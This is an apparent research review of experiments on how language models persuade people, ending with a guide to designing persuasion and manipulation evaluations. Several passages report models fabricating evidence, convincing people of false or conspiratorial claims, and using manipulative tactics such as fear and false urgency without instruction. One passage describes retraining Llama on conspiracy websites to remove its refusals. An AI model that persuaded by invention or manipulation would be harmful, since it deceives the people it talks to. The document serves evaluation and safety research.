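| Thoughts of this kind can change attitudes. | Random assignment to favourable or unfavourable thoughts, with checks on whether people guessed the purpose | The message may not have worked through such thoughts. |
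| Thoughts caused the change. | A parallel design with a defensible case for consistency and no interaction, and agreement with a different way of changing thoughts | Assigned thoughts may work differently from spontaneous ones. |

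## What experiments show about how language models persuade

Language models can now change people's minds more than skilled human persuaders do, at least in written conversation. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people. A conversation with a model about a British policy typically lasted 14 minutes and raised agreement by about 14 points on a 100-point scale, compared with a non-political chat. Elite competitive debaters raised it by 8.3 points and professional canvassers by 6.9, even though both groups could prepare and could win up to £1,000. In the last experiment, people decided how much of a £1 bonus to give to Save the Children. Those who had talked to a model gave 21 pence more than the comparison group, and those who had talked to a canvasser gave 7 pence more.

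Older studies show no such advantage. Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel (2025), in *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models*, combined seven studies that compared models directly with people. Across 17,422 participants, the average difference was close to zero (g = 0.02 standard deviations). Results varied a lot between studies, and seven of the twelve estimates came from single messages rather than conversations. None of the models was newer than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from early 2025.

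Neither result shows how models persuade. A model could beat a debater because its arguments are better or because its long, fluent answers look authoritative. To find out which, researchers have to change something about the conversation, such as its supposed author, its content, or how much people think about it.

### Changing the supposed author

In a source-label experiment, researchers give people the same text but tell them different things about who wrote it. Gallegos, Shani and colleagues showed 1,601 Americans a GPT-4o-written message supporting one of four little-discussed policies, such as letting colleges pay student-athletes (*Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, 2025). One group saw a label naming an expert AI model as the author, another saw a label naming a human policy expert, and a third saw no label.

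Support for the policies rose by an average of 9.74 points on a 100-point scale. It rose 1.04 points less with the AI label than with the human label, a difference that could easily be due to chance (95% CI −2.89 to 0.80). It also rose by almost the same amount with the AI label as with no label. Since every group read a message, some of the 9.74 points may come from asking people the same question twice, but this shouldn't affect the comparison between labels.

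The experiment shows that replacing a human expert's name with an AI's probably reduced persuasion by at most about three points on these policies. It doesn't show that people weighed the arguments. Both labels described the source as an expert, so a reader who assumes that experts are usually right could have relied on either. The messages also used expert endorsement to persuade, so every group saw a source cue regardless of the label.

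In *Dialogues with Large Language Models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, Boissin and colleagues used conversations to test whether a model's arguments would work as well if they were labelled as coming from a human. Their 955 participants held either a conspiracy belief or another "epistemically unwarranted belief", a term used in an earlier version of the paper, *AI reduces conspiracy beliefs even when presented as a human expert*. Dolan (2025) reports in *AI conversations can reduce belief in conspiracies*, a news article on the published study, that the reduction in belief did not depend on whether people thought the AI was a machine or a person.

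*Chatbots Reduce Health-Related Conspiracy Beliefs* describes an experiment in which a chatbot reduced belief more when it was labeled as a human than when it was labeled as an AI. The 554 participants believed a conspiracy theory about COVID-19, with an average confidence of about 84 out of 100. Confidence fell by 12.9 points with the human label and by 7.1 points with the AI label. In the control group, it rose by 0.8 points.

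The contrast with Gallegos and colleagues is unlikely to be due to chance. The two estimates of the label's effect differ by 4.8 points, with a standard error of about 1.9 (p ≈ .01), although one study measured policy support and the other measured confidence in a belief. Gallegos and colleagues also deliberately chose policies on which few people had firm views, and used one message instead of a conversation. But Boissin and colleagues held conversations about questionable beliefs too, so differences in topic and format can't fully explain the contrast.

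The wording of the replies might also matter. The health study used a prompt, adapted from Boissin and colleagues, that rewrites a model's replies to sound human. It removes compliments and summaries of the other person's view, adds small mistakes, and cuts back the amount of information. If only people who saw a human label received rewritten replies, the groups differed in wording as well as label. In Boissin's conversations, the lost information could have cancelled out an advantage of seeming human. The model in the health study was already instructed to keep its replies as short as possible, so they had less information to lose. This explanation is a guess, but an experiment could test it by combining both labels with both wordings.

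People in the health study also rated their partner as more neutral when it was labeled human. A mediation analysis attributed 3.9 points of the 6.1-point label effect to this perception. People who distrust official accounts of the pandemic may well suspect a chatbot of repeating them. But participants may instead have judged their partner neutral because they had come to agree with it. Thought listing has the same problem of reverse causation.

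Even if labeling a reply as written by a chatbot changes how persuasive it is, that would not show that the persuasion was cue-based. A person who sees the label might dismiss the reply unread, or might read the same evidence more critically.

Hackenburg and colleagues never told participants whether they were talking to a person or a machine, so labels can't directly explain the models' advantage over debaters. Some participants may still have guessed which they were talking to.

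### Changing the amount of information

Hackenburg and colleagues suspected that models persuade well because they supply a lot of information quickly. To test this, they made some models write about as much and as fast as the debaters did. They also gave 43 debaters about eight hours with a coaching tool that showed them how their conversations had gone and what the AI would have written at any point.

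| Persuader | Words per message | Delay before a message | Persuasion compared with the unrestricted models |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Elite debaters | 54 | 95 seconds | −6.0 points |
| Debaters after coaching | 59 | 110 seconds | −4.1 points |
| Restricted models | 55 | 92 seconds | −4.2 points |
| Unrestricted models | 294 | Under 1 second | |

The restricted models persuaded no better than the coached debaters. The restriction also cut the number of fact-checkable claims per conversation from about 37 to 12. People's ratings of how strong the arguments were and how much they had learned each fell by about 12 points, while their ratings of how much they enjoyed the conversation and felt understood fell by only 6 or 7.

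Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims closely predicted persuasion (R² = .89). In an earlier *Science* study of 76,977 people and 19 models, Hackenburg and other colleagues also linked persuasion to the number of fact-checkable claims.

The experiment gives good evidence that something about length and speed matters, but weaker evidence that the number of claims does, because the restriction changed all three together. The correlation is based on 13 averages, and the groups differed in many other ways. When Hackenburg and colleagues adjusted for the number of claims, the difference between AI and human persuaders almost disappeared. But the number of claims was not randomly assigned, so this result has the usual weaknesses of mediation analysis.

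Suppose the number of claims really is the cause. Hackenburg and colleagues mention three possible reasons, and leave open which is right:

- Each claim adds a little to the case. If people consider the claims, this is argument-based persuasion.
- A longer list is more likely to include the one argument that matters to a particular person. This is also argument-based, even if the person ignores everything else.
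- People take the number of arguments as a sign that the case is strong. This is cue-based.

The conversations left little time for careful checking. Six replies of 294 words come to about 1,800 words, which would take an average adult about seven minutes to read, or half of a typical conversation. With 37 claims in 14 minutes, a person had about 23 seconds per claim, including the time spent reading and typing their own messages. Few people could have examined every claim, but they may have thought carefully about two or three.

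The ratings of argument strength don't settle the question either, because someone who is impressed by a long list of figures will probably say that the arguments were strong. Comparing people by prior knowledge also doesn't help much. The models' advantage over human persuaders was somewhat larger among people who knew less about the issue (7.0 points, versus 5.4 among those who knew more), but the less knowledgeable group may have been less able to evaluate the claims or may simply have learned more from them.

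### Taking the facts away

Other experiments vary whether the model uses facts. Much of this work grew out of *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024), in which Thomas Costello and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo argue with 2,190 people who believed a conspiracy theory. The model tailored its evidence to each person's reasons for believing it. Their belief fell by about 20% and was still lower two months later.

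Costello and colleagues then tested which parts of the conversation mattered. In *Just the facts*, they used eight versions of the dialogue with 1,297 people, and the effect persisted under most of the changes. They have also examined dialogues with the facts withheld, as have Lin and colleagues, who studied conversations about election candidates.

A comparison of this kind can show that facts contribute to persuasion, but it can't show how people use them, even if a model persuades nobody without them. Suppose a chatbot gives Ruth and Karl eleven statistics in favour of the road charge. Ruth compares several of them with what she knows about local buses and finds them convincing. Karl checks none, but concludes that a plan with so much evidence behind it must be sound. If the chatbot had to argue without statistics, it would probably persuade both of them less, because Ruth would lose arguments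 she had assessed and Karl would lose the cue he had relied on, the amount of evidence.

Withholding facts may also make the replies shorter, vaguer or less confident. A person who asks for evidence and doesn't get any may start to distrust the chatbot, which would make it less persuasive than if evidence had never come up.

To tell Ruth and Karl apart, a researcher would also have to vary the quality of the statistics, as in the experiments with strong and weak arguments.

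### True and false claims

The total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did (R² = .89, compared with .75). Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion. People could hardly tell when a persuader was giving false information, and the share of inaccurate claims a persuader made correlated only .05 with the feeling that the persuader had lied or made things up.

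In the *Science* study, the methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate. That matters for public debate, but it is weak evidence about how much people thought. A person can't discover by reflection alone that a figure for hospital waiting times is wrong, because she would need to know the real figure or look it up. If she accepts the figure and reasons carefully from it, the persuasion is still argument-based.

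Insensitivity to a flaw is a stronger sign of cue-based persuasion when readers could have noticed the flaw themselves, such as a conclusion that doesn't follow from the evidence. Even then it is not conclusive, since the Nijmegen students had many thoughts about the oral exam and still missed the planted flaws.

Researchers can also tell a persuader to argue for something false. In experiments by Philipp Schoenegger and colleagues, people answered quiz questions while either a model or a person with a financial incentive to succeed tried to steer them towards the right answer or a wrong one. In the study that Hölbling and colleagues include in their meta-analysis, Claude 3.5 Sonnet got people to choose the answer it argued for more often than the human persuaders did.

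The researcher knows the right answers to a quiz, so comparing persuasion toward right answers with persuasion toward wrong ones shows how much a persuader gains from being right. But someone who doesn't know the answer may follow a wrong suggestion because the explanation seems plausible or because the persuader sounds sure, and their choice is the same in both cases.

Schoenegger and colleagues looked for evidence of the second explanation in the wording. Part of the model's advantage seemed to come from its more frequent use of maximizers, words that express complete conviction, such as "absolutely". But in the conversations Hackenburg and colleagues studied, the models used fewer maximizers than the human persuaders, and adjusting for these words didn't reduce the models' advantage. A confident tone may therefore help models persuade people in a quiz without being essential to their persuasiveness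 in general.

Language models can persuade people of false claims. Hackenburg and colleagues cite a 2026 paper by Costello and colleagues in which models convinced people to believe conspiracy theories, whereas the original dialogues had reduced such beliefs.

### Trying to make people think more

None of the experiments so far set out to change how much people thought. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, did. They ran one experiment on immigration with 1,862 Americans and another on school education with 1,819. GPT-4 argued against each person's existing view in one of four ways:

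- a single general message
- a single message tailored to the person
- a six-turn conversation in which the model argued directly
- a six-turn "motivational interview", in which the model drew out the person's own reasons for changing

The two conversations did not persuade more than the single messages, although Argyle and colleagues had expected them to do so by increasing elaboration. Most treatments changed attitudes by 2.5 to 4 percentage points. The motivational interview was often the least effective and had no reliable effect on attitudes to immigration. The experiments were large enough to detect differences between treatments of about 1.5 to 2 points, so a big advantage for conversation is unlikely, at least for conversations this short.

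Argyle and colleagues warn against reading too much into their results, but still conclude that theories of elaboration may need revision or even replacement. That conclusion goes further than the evidence. The checks they present alongside their results cover the model's text, and show that the four treatments differed in presentation but made broadly similar arguments. They don't show that people in the conversations thought more about those arguments. People who read a single message may have thought about them just as much, and people in a conversation may have spent their effort on typing replies.

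The prediction also differs slightly from that of the elaboration likelihood model, in which the effect of more thinking depends on how strong the arguments are. Since the experiment kept the arguments similar, extra thinking could have made some of them more persuasive and others less, leaving the average unchanged. People had reason to look for objections, too, because every message opposed their view on a divisive topic. A better test would vary argument quality and check whether quality matters more in conversation.

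Another chatbot study suggests that thinking can change beliefs even when the model mainly asks questions. In *Using an AI-powered “street epistemologist” chatbot and reflection tasks* (2024), a chatbot asked people to justify the conspiracy theories they believed, and their belief tended to weaken. Belief also tended to weaken when people only considered their reasons and reservations without a chatbot, so facts supplied by a model can't explain that result. Belief was less likely to weaken among people who said its accuracy was important to them, perhaps because they had already thought about it.

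The motivational interviews worked in a similar way but had weak effects. Reflection may weaken belief in a conspiracy theory more easily than it changes a political opinion, because a person who tries to explain how a plot worked may notice gaps in the story. An opinion about how many immigrants to admit depends partly on values, which don't have gaps of that kind.

### Measuring people during and after conversations

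Most studies measure attitudes once before a conversation and once after it. In *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026) also asked people after every message from GPT-5 how much they agreed with a claim. Their system, PersuasionTrace, shows when in a conversation people change their minds.

The team sorted 84 people into two groups by how their answers changed. In one group, 44 people hardly changed their answers. The other 40 moved a long way early in the conversation and then partly drifted back. These groups are a helpful description, but the sorting method will divide people into groups even if they lie along a continuum.

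An early jump could come from a quick impression of the model, which people later correct as they think. It could also come from an excellent opening argument, if people think of objections only later. Repeated ratings can't separate these explanations, and asking people for several ratings may make them think more or try to be consistent.

Moore and colleagues also had a language model score each message for appeals to logic, emotion and authority. In their standard group of 32 people, conversations with more appeals to authority were less persuasive (p = .048), and they found a similar link in 750 older debates. Appeals to logic had no clear association with persuasion in either dataset. These results don't show that appeals to authority reduce persuasion, because the persuading model chose its appeals during the conversation and may have cited experts and institutions when someone was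 already resisting.

PersuasionTrace includes simulated people for testing models more cheaply. It gives each one a sensitivity to logic, authority or emotion, then calculates how each message changes that person's beliefs. A language model rated the simulated people 81 out of 100 for human-likeness and real participants 80. But the simulation can't provide evidence about how people process arguments, since the researchers wrote the process into it.

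In *LLMs can persuade only psychologically susceptible humans on societal issues* (Carrillo, Citraro and colleagues, 2026), 770 adults in Italy had four weekly conversations with one of four models about climate change, health misinformation or anxiety about mathematics. After each conversation, they rated how strongly they held their original view and how much the conversation had changed it. Most stayed close to their earlier ratings. People who trusted language models more reported more opinion change, as did people with a higher need for cognition.

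Of those two predictors, trust in the source suggests that the model's identity worked as a cue, while enjoyment of thinking suggests elaboration. Neither was randomly assigned, and people who trust chatbots may be more willing to report that a chatbot influenced them. The study also had no comparison group that talked about something else. The word "only" in the title is therefore too strong. In the first three rounds of each conversation, participants could choose ready-made replies such as "Are you sure about what you wrote?", so they may have been more critical than people usually are with a chatbot.

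After each session, participants wrote at least 50 words about their current thoughts on the topic, a task close to thought listing. Carrillo and colleagues measured the length, variety of vocabulary and emotional tone of these texts. Coding them for favourability and target would reveal more about persuasion, such as whether people who trusted the model wrote about its arguments or about the model itself. A brief search of the research-paper archive arXiv found no experiment that combined thought listing with persuasion by a language model.

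In the longest follow-up, Hackenburg and colleagues contacted their participants again in September 2026. Among 2,782 people who rated the policies again, typically ten months after the conversation, most of the effect had disappeared.

| Persuader | Effect straight after the conversation | Effect at follow-up | 95% confidence interval at follow-up |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| AI | 12.9 points | 1.9 points | 0.4 to 3.3 |
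| Human | 7.3 points | 0.4 points | −1.1 to 1.9 |

Hackenburg and colleagues considered whether the models' long, fast replies left people less opportunity to evaluate and dispute the claims. If so, the models' effects should have faded faster than those of human persuaders. They report no sign of this, since 14% of the AI effect remained, compared with 5% of the human effect.

The comparison doesn't establish whether the models persuaded people through more careful thinking than humans did, less, or about the same. If we treat the immediate effects as exact, the confidence intervals are consistent with the models' effect keeping 3% to 26% of its size and the human effect keeping 0% to 26%. Both effects shrank too much to fit the usual picture of a durable argument-based attitude, although ten months is a long time for the effect of a 14-minute conversation to last, given everything else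 people hear about politics.

### Why the text cannot show the route

Experiments with people are expensive, so researchers may instead try to work out how models persuade by reading what they write. In *Spontaneous Persuasion*, Poungpeth, Clark and Mitra (2026) examined conversations in which a model answered everyday questions without being asked to persuade. They turned 40 Reddit posts into opening questions and had five models talk to simulated users. One of the five models, Gemini 2.5 Flash, then labelled the persuasive techniques in 7,657 replies.

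All but three of the models' replies contained at least one persuasive technique. Logical appeals appeared in 68.9% of them, compared with 22.6% of 372 popular human comments on the same posts. The human comments used more negative emotion and personal testimony. Poungpeth and colleagues conclude that models persuade mainly along the central route, while people lean towards the peripheral route.

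The conclusion doesn't follow from the data, because the study had no recipients. The route depends on how a person processes a message, and the same sentence can persuade by either route.

| Sentence in a case for the road charge | A reader who thinks about it | A reader who doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| "In a study of 14 cities, charges made buses 9% faster." | Asks whether those cities are like hers, and decides that they are. | Is impressed that there is a study. |
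| "My mother waits forty minutes for a bus in the rain." | Considers how many people wait that long and whether a charge would help them. | Feels sorry for the mother and agrees. |

A model that fills its replies with evidence gives people more reasons to think about, but the statistics, references and length can also persuade someone who doesn't examine the evidence. The contrast between logical models and emotional people therefore describes only how they write.

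Such an audit still shows what models write and how instructions change it. When Poungpeth and colleagues told the models to be persuasive, logical appeals became more common, and invitations to reflect fell from about 21% of replies to 3.7%. If people think less without such invitations, explicit attempts at persuasion could depend more on cues than ordinary conversations do. Testing this would require having people read both kinds of reply.

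*Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (2026) compares how people and language models choose their arguments, but notes that the elaboration likelihood model describes the person being persuaded. A rehearsed argument repeated to everyone could still convince someone who thinks it through. The paper calls for experiments that compare human persuaders with models such as OpenAI's o3 while varying whether recipients take the central or the peripheral route.

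## Designing an evaluation of a language model

An evaluator can use a design like that of the razor experiment to study how a language model persuades people. The model argues for a position using sound or flawed arguments, with or without a cue, and the evaluator compares how far people's attitudes move in each condition. This is harder to do in conversation than with printed advertisements, because the model can depart from the arguments the evaluator gave it.

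### The core design

The evaluator randomly assigns each participant to one of five conversations. In four of them, the model argues for a policy such as the road charge, using a different combination of sound or flawed arguments with the cue present or absent. In the fifth, the control, the model discusses an unrelated topic, such as planning a holiday, for about the same length of time.

The sound and flawed arguments should contain the same promised benefits and differ only in how well the evidence supports them, as in the bus arguments with and without the new bus lanes. A pretest should confirm that attentive readers notice the flaw.

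Each experiment should vary only one cue. If the model sounds more confident and also cites more studies, nobody can tell which of the two mattered.

| Cue | With the cue | Without the cue | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated authority | The start screen says that transport experts trained the assistant. | The start screen gives a neutral description of the same length. | People may reasonably treat expertise as evidence that the figures are right. |
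| Confident tone | "Buses will definitely be faster." | "Buses will be faster." | People may take the extra confidence as information about how likely the benefit is. |
| Volume of citations | Ten references support background facts that nobody disputes. | The same facts appear without references. | References make replies longer, and some people may look them up. |

Stated authority is the easiest cue to control because it appears before the conversation and doesn't depend on what the model writes. Tone and citations are closer to how models ordinarily write, so they are worth testing once the basic design works.

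The control conversation measures how much attitudes change when people simply answer the same questions twice. In *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues, 2026), 835 Americans read texts on ten political issues. GPT-4's texts changed attitudes no more than a neutral text did (d = −0.01). Without the neutral text, researchers could have mistaken any change among GPT-4's readers for persuasion.

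If the control group also sees arguments for the position, the evaluation measures how much more persuasive the model is than those arguments, rather than the model's full effect. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) tested Google's Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. The control group turned over cards with one-sided arguments about a policy, an investment or a food supplement. The cards were unusually persuasive about supplements, which may be one reason why the model seemed least persuasive on that topic.

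If the sample is large enough, the evaluator should add high- and low-motivation conditions by varying where and when the charge would start. The evaluator should also use several policies, because a result from only one could depend on a peculiarity of the bus argument.

### Fixed messages first

The first experiment should use fixed messages, so that everyone in a condition reads the same text. The evaluator can ask the model for thirty versions of each message and choose sound and flawed versions that match. Choosing among drafts keeps more of the model's own style than rewriting them does.

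| Feature | How to check that it matches |
|---|---|
| Length | Count the words. |
| Number of claims | Count the statements that someone could check. |
| Tone | Ask judges who don't know the condition to rate confidence and warmth. |
| Accuracy | Compare each claim with a reliable source. |

Software such as the *Persuasion Index* (Gong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) can help with tone. It scores English texts on 15 dimensions, such as evidence, authority and urgency, using word lists and fixed rules. An evaluator could use it to check whether the flawed messages appeal to authority more often than the sound ones. The index can't confirm that the flawed messages are flawed, because it doesn't measure whether claims are true or inferences are valid.

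Fixed messages test most cleanly how people respond to the arguments and the cue, but they may understate how much a model can persuade. In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, the *Science* study of 76,977 people, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues compared conversations with 200-word messages. GPT-4o's message changed attitudes by 6.1 points, and its conversations changed them by 2.9 points more. GPT-4.5's message changed them by 6.9 points, and its conversations by 3.6 more. Argyle and colleagues found no such advantage for conversation, so an evaluator shouldn't assume that the size or pattern of the effects found with fixed messages carries over to dialogue.

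### What dialogue breaks

In live dialogue, the evaluator controls the instructions but no longer the text, so differences between participants lead to different conversations. Ruth might ask whether anything else had changed in the other city, while Karl might ask nothing and get a longer list of benefits.

The evaluator should therefore compare everyone assigned to sound arguments with everyone assigned to flawed ones, whatever happened in their conversations. Dropping the conversations that went off course would remove more people like Ruth from one group than from the other. Adjusting for length or number of claims afterwards has a similar problem, because sceptical people may prompt the model to give more evidence.

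The model may also repair a flawed argument. When Ruth asks her question, it may reply that the bus lanes could explain the faster buses, or give better evidence. Suppose this happens in 30% of the conversations assigned to flawed arguments. If the flaw reduces persuasion by 8 points and repaired arguments persuade as well as sound ones, the measured difference will be 0.7 × 8 = 5.6 points.

Dividing 5.6 by 0.7 recovers the 8 points, but the result applies only to people whose conversations would have kept the flaw, and they probably ask fewer critical questions than others. The calculation also fails if admitting a flaw itself affects persuasion, for example by making the model seem honest. The evaluator should report both figures and how often repairs occurred.

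Some models refuse to argue badly, or to persuade at all. Dalmiere and colleagues started with a version of Llama 3.1 already altered to refuse less, but it still refused an instruction to make text more persuasive. They overcame this by training it on conspiracy websites. That was reasonable for a study of training methods, but an evaluator who did the same would no longer be testing the model that people use.

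A better approach is to give the model a file of approved evidence and tell it to use nothing else. In the flawed condition, the file would contain the bus-lane evidence and no better study. A second program could check each draft reply and have the model replace any that uses other evidence. All conditions need the same checks, because checking delays replies and the delay may affect persuasion. If the model still refuses, the evaluator should record the refusal as a result and keep the participant in the analysis.

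The conversations meant to use sound arguments need checking too. Carrillo and colleagues used an automatic classifier to look for fallacies and found them in about one turn in six, for both models and people. The exact rate is doubtful because the classifier worked on machine translations from Italian, but the result is still a good reason to have coders judge the arguments in every condition without knowing which condition they are reading.

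A model can also use cues that its prompt didn't ask for. Akbulut and colleagues gave Gemini a hidden goal and, in one condition, didn't tell it to use manipulative tactics. In that condition, 8.8% of its replies in the policy conversations still contained at least one of the eight tactics they looked for, such as appeals to fear or false urgency. Telling a model to leave out a cue may therefore not be enough to keep it out.

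### Fabricated evidence

A model can invent a well-designed study. Suppose it tells Ruth that researchers randomly assigned 40 cities to introduce a road charge or wait, and that buses became faster only in the cities with a charge. Ruth can't know from the conversation that the study doesn't exist, and its design answers her objection about bus lanes. She has favourable thoughts, rates the argument highly, and changes her attitude by thinking carefully about the reasons.

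In a pretest, this argument would count as strong. An evaluator who used perceived strength as the only measure of quality could end up rewarding a model for inventing better studies. The evaluator therefore needs three separate judgments:

| Judgment | Who makes it | The invented study |
|---|---|---|
| Perceived strength | Readers in a pretest | High |
| Soundness: would the evidence support the conclusion if it were true? | Trained coders | High |
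| Accuracy: is the evidence true? | Fact-checkers | False |

Fact-checkers should code each claim as accurate, inaccurate or impossible to verify, and note separately whether each cited source exists, because a model can cite a real study for a figure that doesn't appear in it. They should also mark the claims on which the conclusion depends, because getting the year of a bus survey wrong matters less than inventing its result.

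Fact-checking can be done on a large scale. In the *Science* study, Hackenburg and colleagues used language models and professional fact-checkers to assess 466,769 claims. Without such checks, an evaluator could easily miss that two models with the same effect on attitudes and the same sensitivity to sound arguments differ greatly in how much of their evidence is false.

In the core design, accuracy should be the same in the sound and flawed conditions. One way to achieve this is to set the evidence in a clearly fictional city, so that no claim about the real world is false. Akbulut and colleagues used invented investments and supplements, partly to avoid real harm. The disadvantage of invented material is that people can't draw on what they already know to challenge it.

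To study fabrication, an evaluator can add a separate condition in which the reasoning is sound but the evidence is invented. If the invented evidence persuades people as well as true evidence does, the evaluator can infer little about how much they thought, because thinking alone couldn't have exposed the invention. Giving half the participants a way to look up the evidence would show how many people check it and how much checking protects them.

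### What to measure, in order

1. Measure the prior attitude on a scale from 0 to 100, a few days before the conversation and among questions on other topics. Dalmiere and colleagues found that the effects of their texts depended on people's initial attitudes.
2. Hold the conversation. Fix the number of exchanges, and tell people beforehand how long it will take.
3. Measure the attitude again with the same few questions.
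4. Ask people to list the thoughts they had during the conversation. They shouldn't be able to scroll back through it.
5. Ask how confident they are in each thought.
6. Ask how certain they are of their attitude, and how likely they think the promised benefits are.
7. Check whether they noticed the cue, understood the arguments and guessed the purpose of the study. Ratings of argument strength also belong here.
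8. Measure the attitude again after about a month.
9. Explain the study and correct every false or misleading statement.

The evaluator can add a measure of behaviour after the sixth step. Akbulut and colleagues asked people whether they wanted to sign a petition or give up part of their bonus for the cause. Such choices require people to give something up, so they are less likely to make them just to please the researcher.

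A month is a reasonable delay because enough of the effect may remain to measure. In the *Science* study, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's immediate effect persisted after a month. In the later comparison with debaters, most of the effect had disappeared after ten months.

The last two steps conflict. Correcting people on the first day prevents a clean measure of how long the persuasion lasted, but waiting a month gives them time to repeat a false claim to friends or act on it. An ethics committee may accept the delay if the arguments concern a fictional city. If people heard fabricated evidence about the real world, or advice on health or money, they should receive the corrections the same day, and the follow-up can test whether the corrections worked.

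Every participant should receive the corrections, including those who leave early or ignore the follow-up. The corrections should name the flaw, because people who learn only that "some of the information was misleading" won't know which belief to give up. Akbulut and colleagues used a video and a written explanation, followed by a compulsory quiz to check that people had understood.

### An invented result

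Suppose an evaluator uses stated authority as the cue and finds these changes in support for the road charge, in points above the control conversation:

| | Cue present | Cue absent |
|---|---:|---:|
| Sound arguments | 12 | 11 |
| Flawed arguments | 9 | 3 |

Suppose also that each of the four groups has 500 people, and that changes within a group have a standard deviation of 20 points.

| Comparison | Calculation | Effect | 95% confidence interval |
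|---|---|---:|---:|
| Average argument effect | (12 + 11)/2 − (9 + 3)/2 | 5.5 | 3.7 to 7.3 |
| Average cue effect | (12 + 9)/2 − (11 + 3)/2 | 3.5 | 1.7 to 5.3 |
| Cue effect with sound arguments | 12 − 11 | 1 | −1.5 to 3.5 |
| Cue effect with flawed arguments | 9 − 3 | 6 | 3.5 to 8.5 |
| Difference between the cue effects | 6 − 1 | 5 | 1.5 to 8.5 |

The cue added 6 points to flawed arguments but only 1 to sound ones, so its average effect of 3.5 points describes neither kind well. Similarly, sound arguments had an advantage of 8 points over flawed ones without the cue and 3 points with it. The averages suggest that argument quality mattered somewhat more than the cue, but they don't show that the effect of each depended on the other.

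At least some people must have responded to argument quality, because without the authority, the flaw reduced the model's persuasive effect by 8 points. With the authority, flawed arguments were three-quarters as persuasive as sound ones. If the model had argued only from sound evidence, the evaluator would have found a cue effect of 1 point and might have concluded that the start screen was harmless.

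The result doesn't explain why the cue helped flawed arguments so much. The other measures can help to narrow this down.

| Possible explanation | What else the evaluator should find |
|---|---|
| People trusted the experts and examined the arguments less. | With the cue, people list fewer thoughts about the arguments, and fewer mention the bus lanes. |
| The experts' name made people read the flawed evidence more charitably. | People list as many thoughts about the arguments, but more favourable ones. |
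| People noticed the flaw but assumed that the experts had allowed for it. | Thoughts mention both the bus lanes and the experts. |
| Sound arguments had already moved people as far as they would go. | The cue also helps sound arguments among people who started far from the top of the scale. |

Only the first of these is cue-based persuasion in the usual sense. The third might be sensible if experts really had trained the assistant and checked its evidence. Comparing people with high and low motivation would also help to separate them. If people were using the authority to save effort, its effect on flawed arguments should shrink when the charge would affect them personally. The effect could stay the same or grow if they were treating the authority as evidence.

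The follow-up is unlikely to detect the difference between the cue effects. If 40% of every effect remained after a month, the 5-point difference would shrink to 2 points, and detecting it would take more than 12,000 people.

### Other patterns

Other results would call for different readings. The four numbers in each row are again changes above the control conversation.

| Sound, cue | Sound, no cue | Flawed, cue | Flawed, no cue | Most likely reading | What to rule out |
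|---:|---:|---:|---:|---|---|
| 12 | 12 | 3 | 3 | People responded to the arguments and ignored the cue. | The flaw was so obvious that noticing it took no thought, or people missed the cue. |
| 10 | 4 | 10 | 4 | People relied on the cue. | The flaw was too subtle even for people who were thinking. |
| 12 | 8 | 7 | 3 | Arguments and cue both had an effect, and the effects added up. | Some people used only the arguments and others only the cue. |
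| 13 | 8 | 1 | 4 | The cue made people think more, or made them more confident in their thoughts. | The cue made the model's tone or wording differ between conditions. |
| 5 | 11 | 2 | 3 | People distrusted the source and discounted what it argued. | The start screen made people suspect the purpose of the study. |
| 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 | Something common to all four conversations persuaded people. | The model repaired the flaws, or the start screen went unread. |

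In the fourth row, the average cue effect is only 1 point, because the cue adds 5 points to sound arguments and takes 3 away from flawed ones. Either more thinking or more confidence would produce this pattern. To tell which occurred, the evaluator can compare how many thoughts people listed about the arguments with how confident they were in those thoughts.

The result in the last row is realistic and would be the most frustrating. Everyone heard that buses would be faster, and that promise alone may have persuaded them. The listed thoughts could show whether people at least considered the promise, and the transcripts could show whether the flaws remained throughout the conversation.

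### Harmful means and harmful outcomes

Developers and regulators usually want to know whether a model manipulates people, which is a different question from whether it persuades them through cues. Akbulut and colleagues treat manipulation as persuasion that deliberately bypasses a person's reasoning, for instance by exploiting a bias or misrepresenting information. Rational persuasion offers relevant facts and sound reasons, and succeeds only if the evidence holds up when the person examines it.

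They then distinguish two kinds of harm. Process harm comes from the means of persuasion, so a manipulative attempt wrongs a person even if it fails. Outcome harm occurs only if the attempt succeeds and leaves the person worse off.

| | The person is no worse off | The person is worse off |
|---|---|---|
| Honest means | Ruth hears accurate evidence and supports a plan that helps her. | Ruth hears accurate evidence and supports a plan that unexpectedly fails. |
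| Manipulative means | False urgency frightens Karl into seeing a doctor he needed to see. | False urgency frightens Karl into buying a supplement that makes him ill. |

Official definitions differ in how they combine means and outcomes. In September 2025, Google DeepMind (2025) added harmful manipulation to the dangerous capabilities it tracks. Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025) quotes the definition, which covers models that someone could misuse to "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviors in identified high stakes contexts". The current version of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) covers misuse that could reasonably result in large-scale harm. Both versions describe the danger mainly by its outcome.

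*Protecting people from harmful manipulation* (King, 2026), Google DeepMind's plain-language account of the experiments, describes manipulation as exploiting people's vulnerabilities to trick them into harmful choices. Under this description, both the means and the outcome must be bad. Karl's frightened visit to the doctor would count as manipulation under Akbulut and colleagues' account but not under King's, even though both accounts come from Google DeepMind.

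Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act bans practices that use subliminal techniques or exploit vulnerabilities, but according to Akbulut and colleagues, only when they cause or are likely to cause significant harm. Providers of the most advanced general-purpose models can also follow a code of practice. In a statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*, the experts who led the drafting of the code's safety chapter describe it as voluntary. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains that harmful manipulation is one of four risks that providers must always assess under the code.

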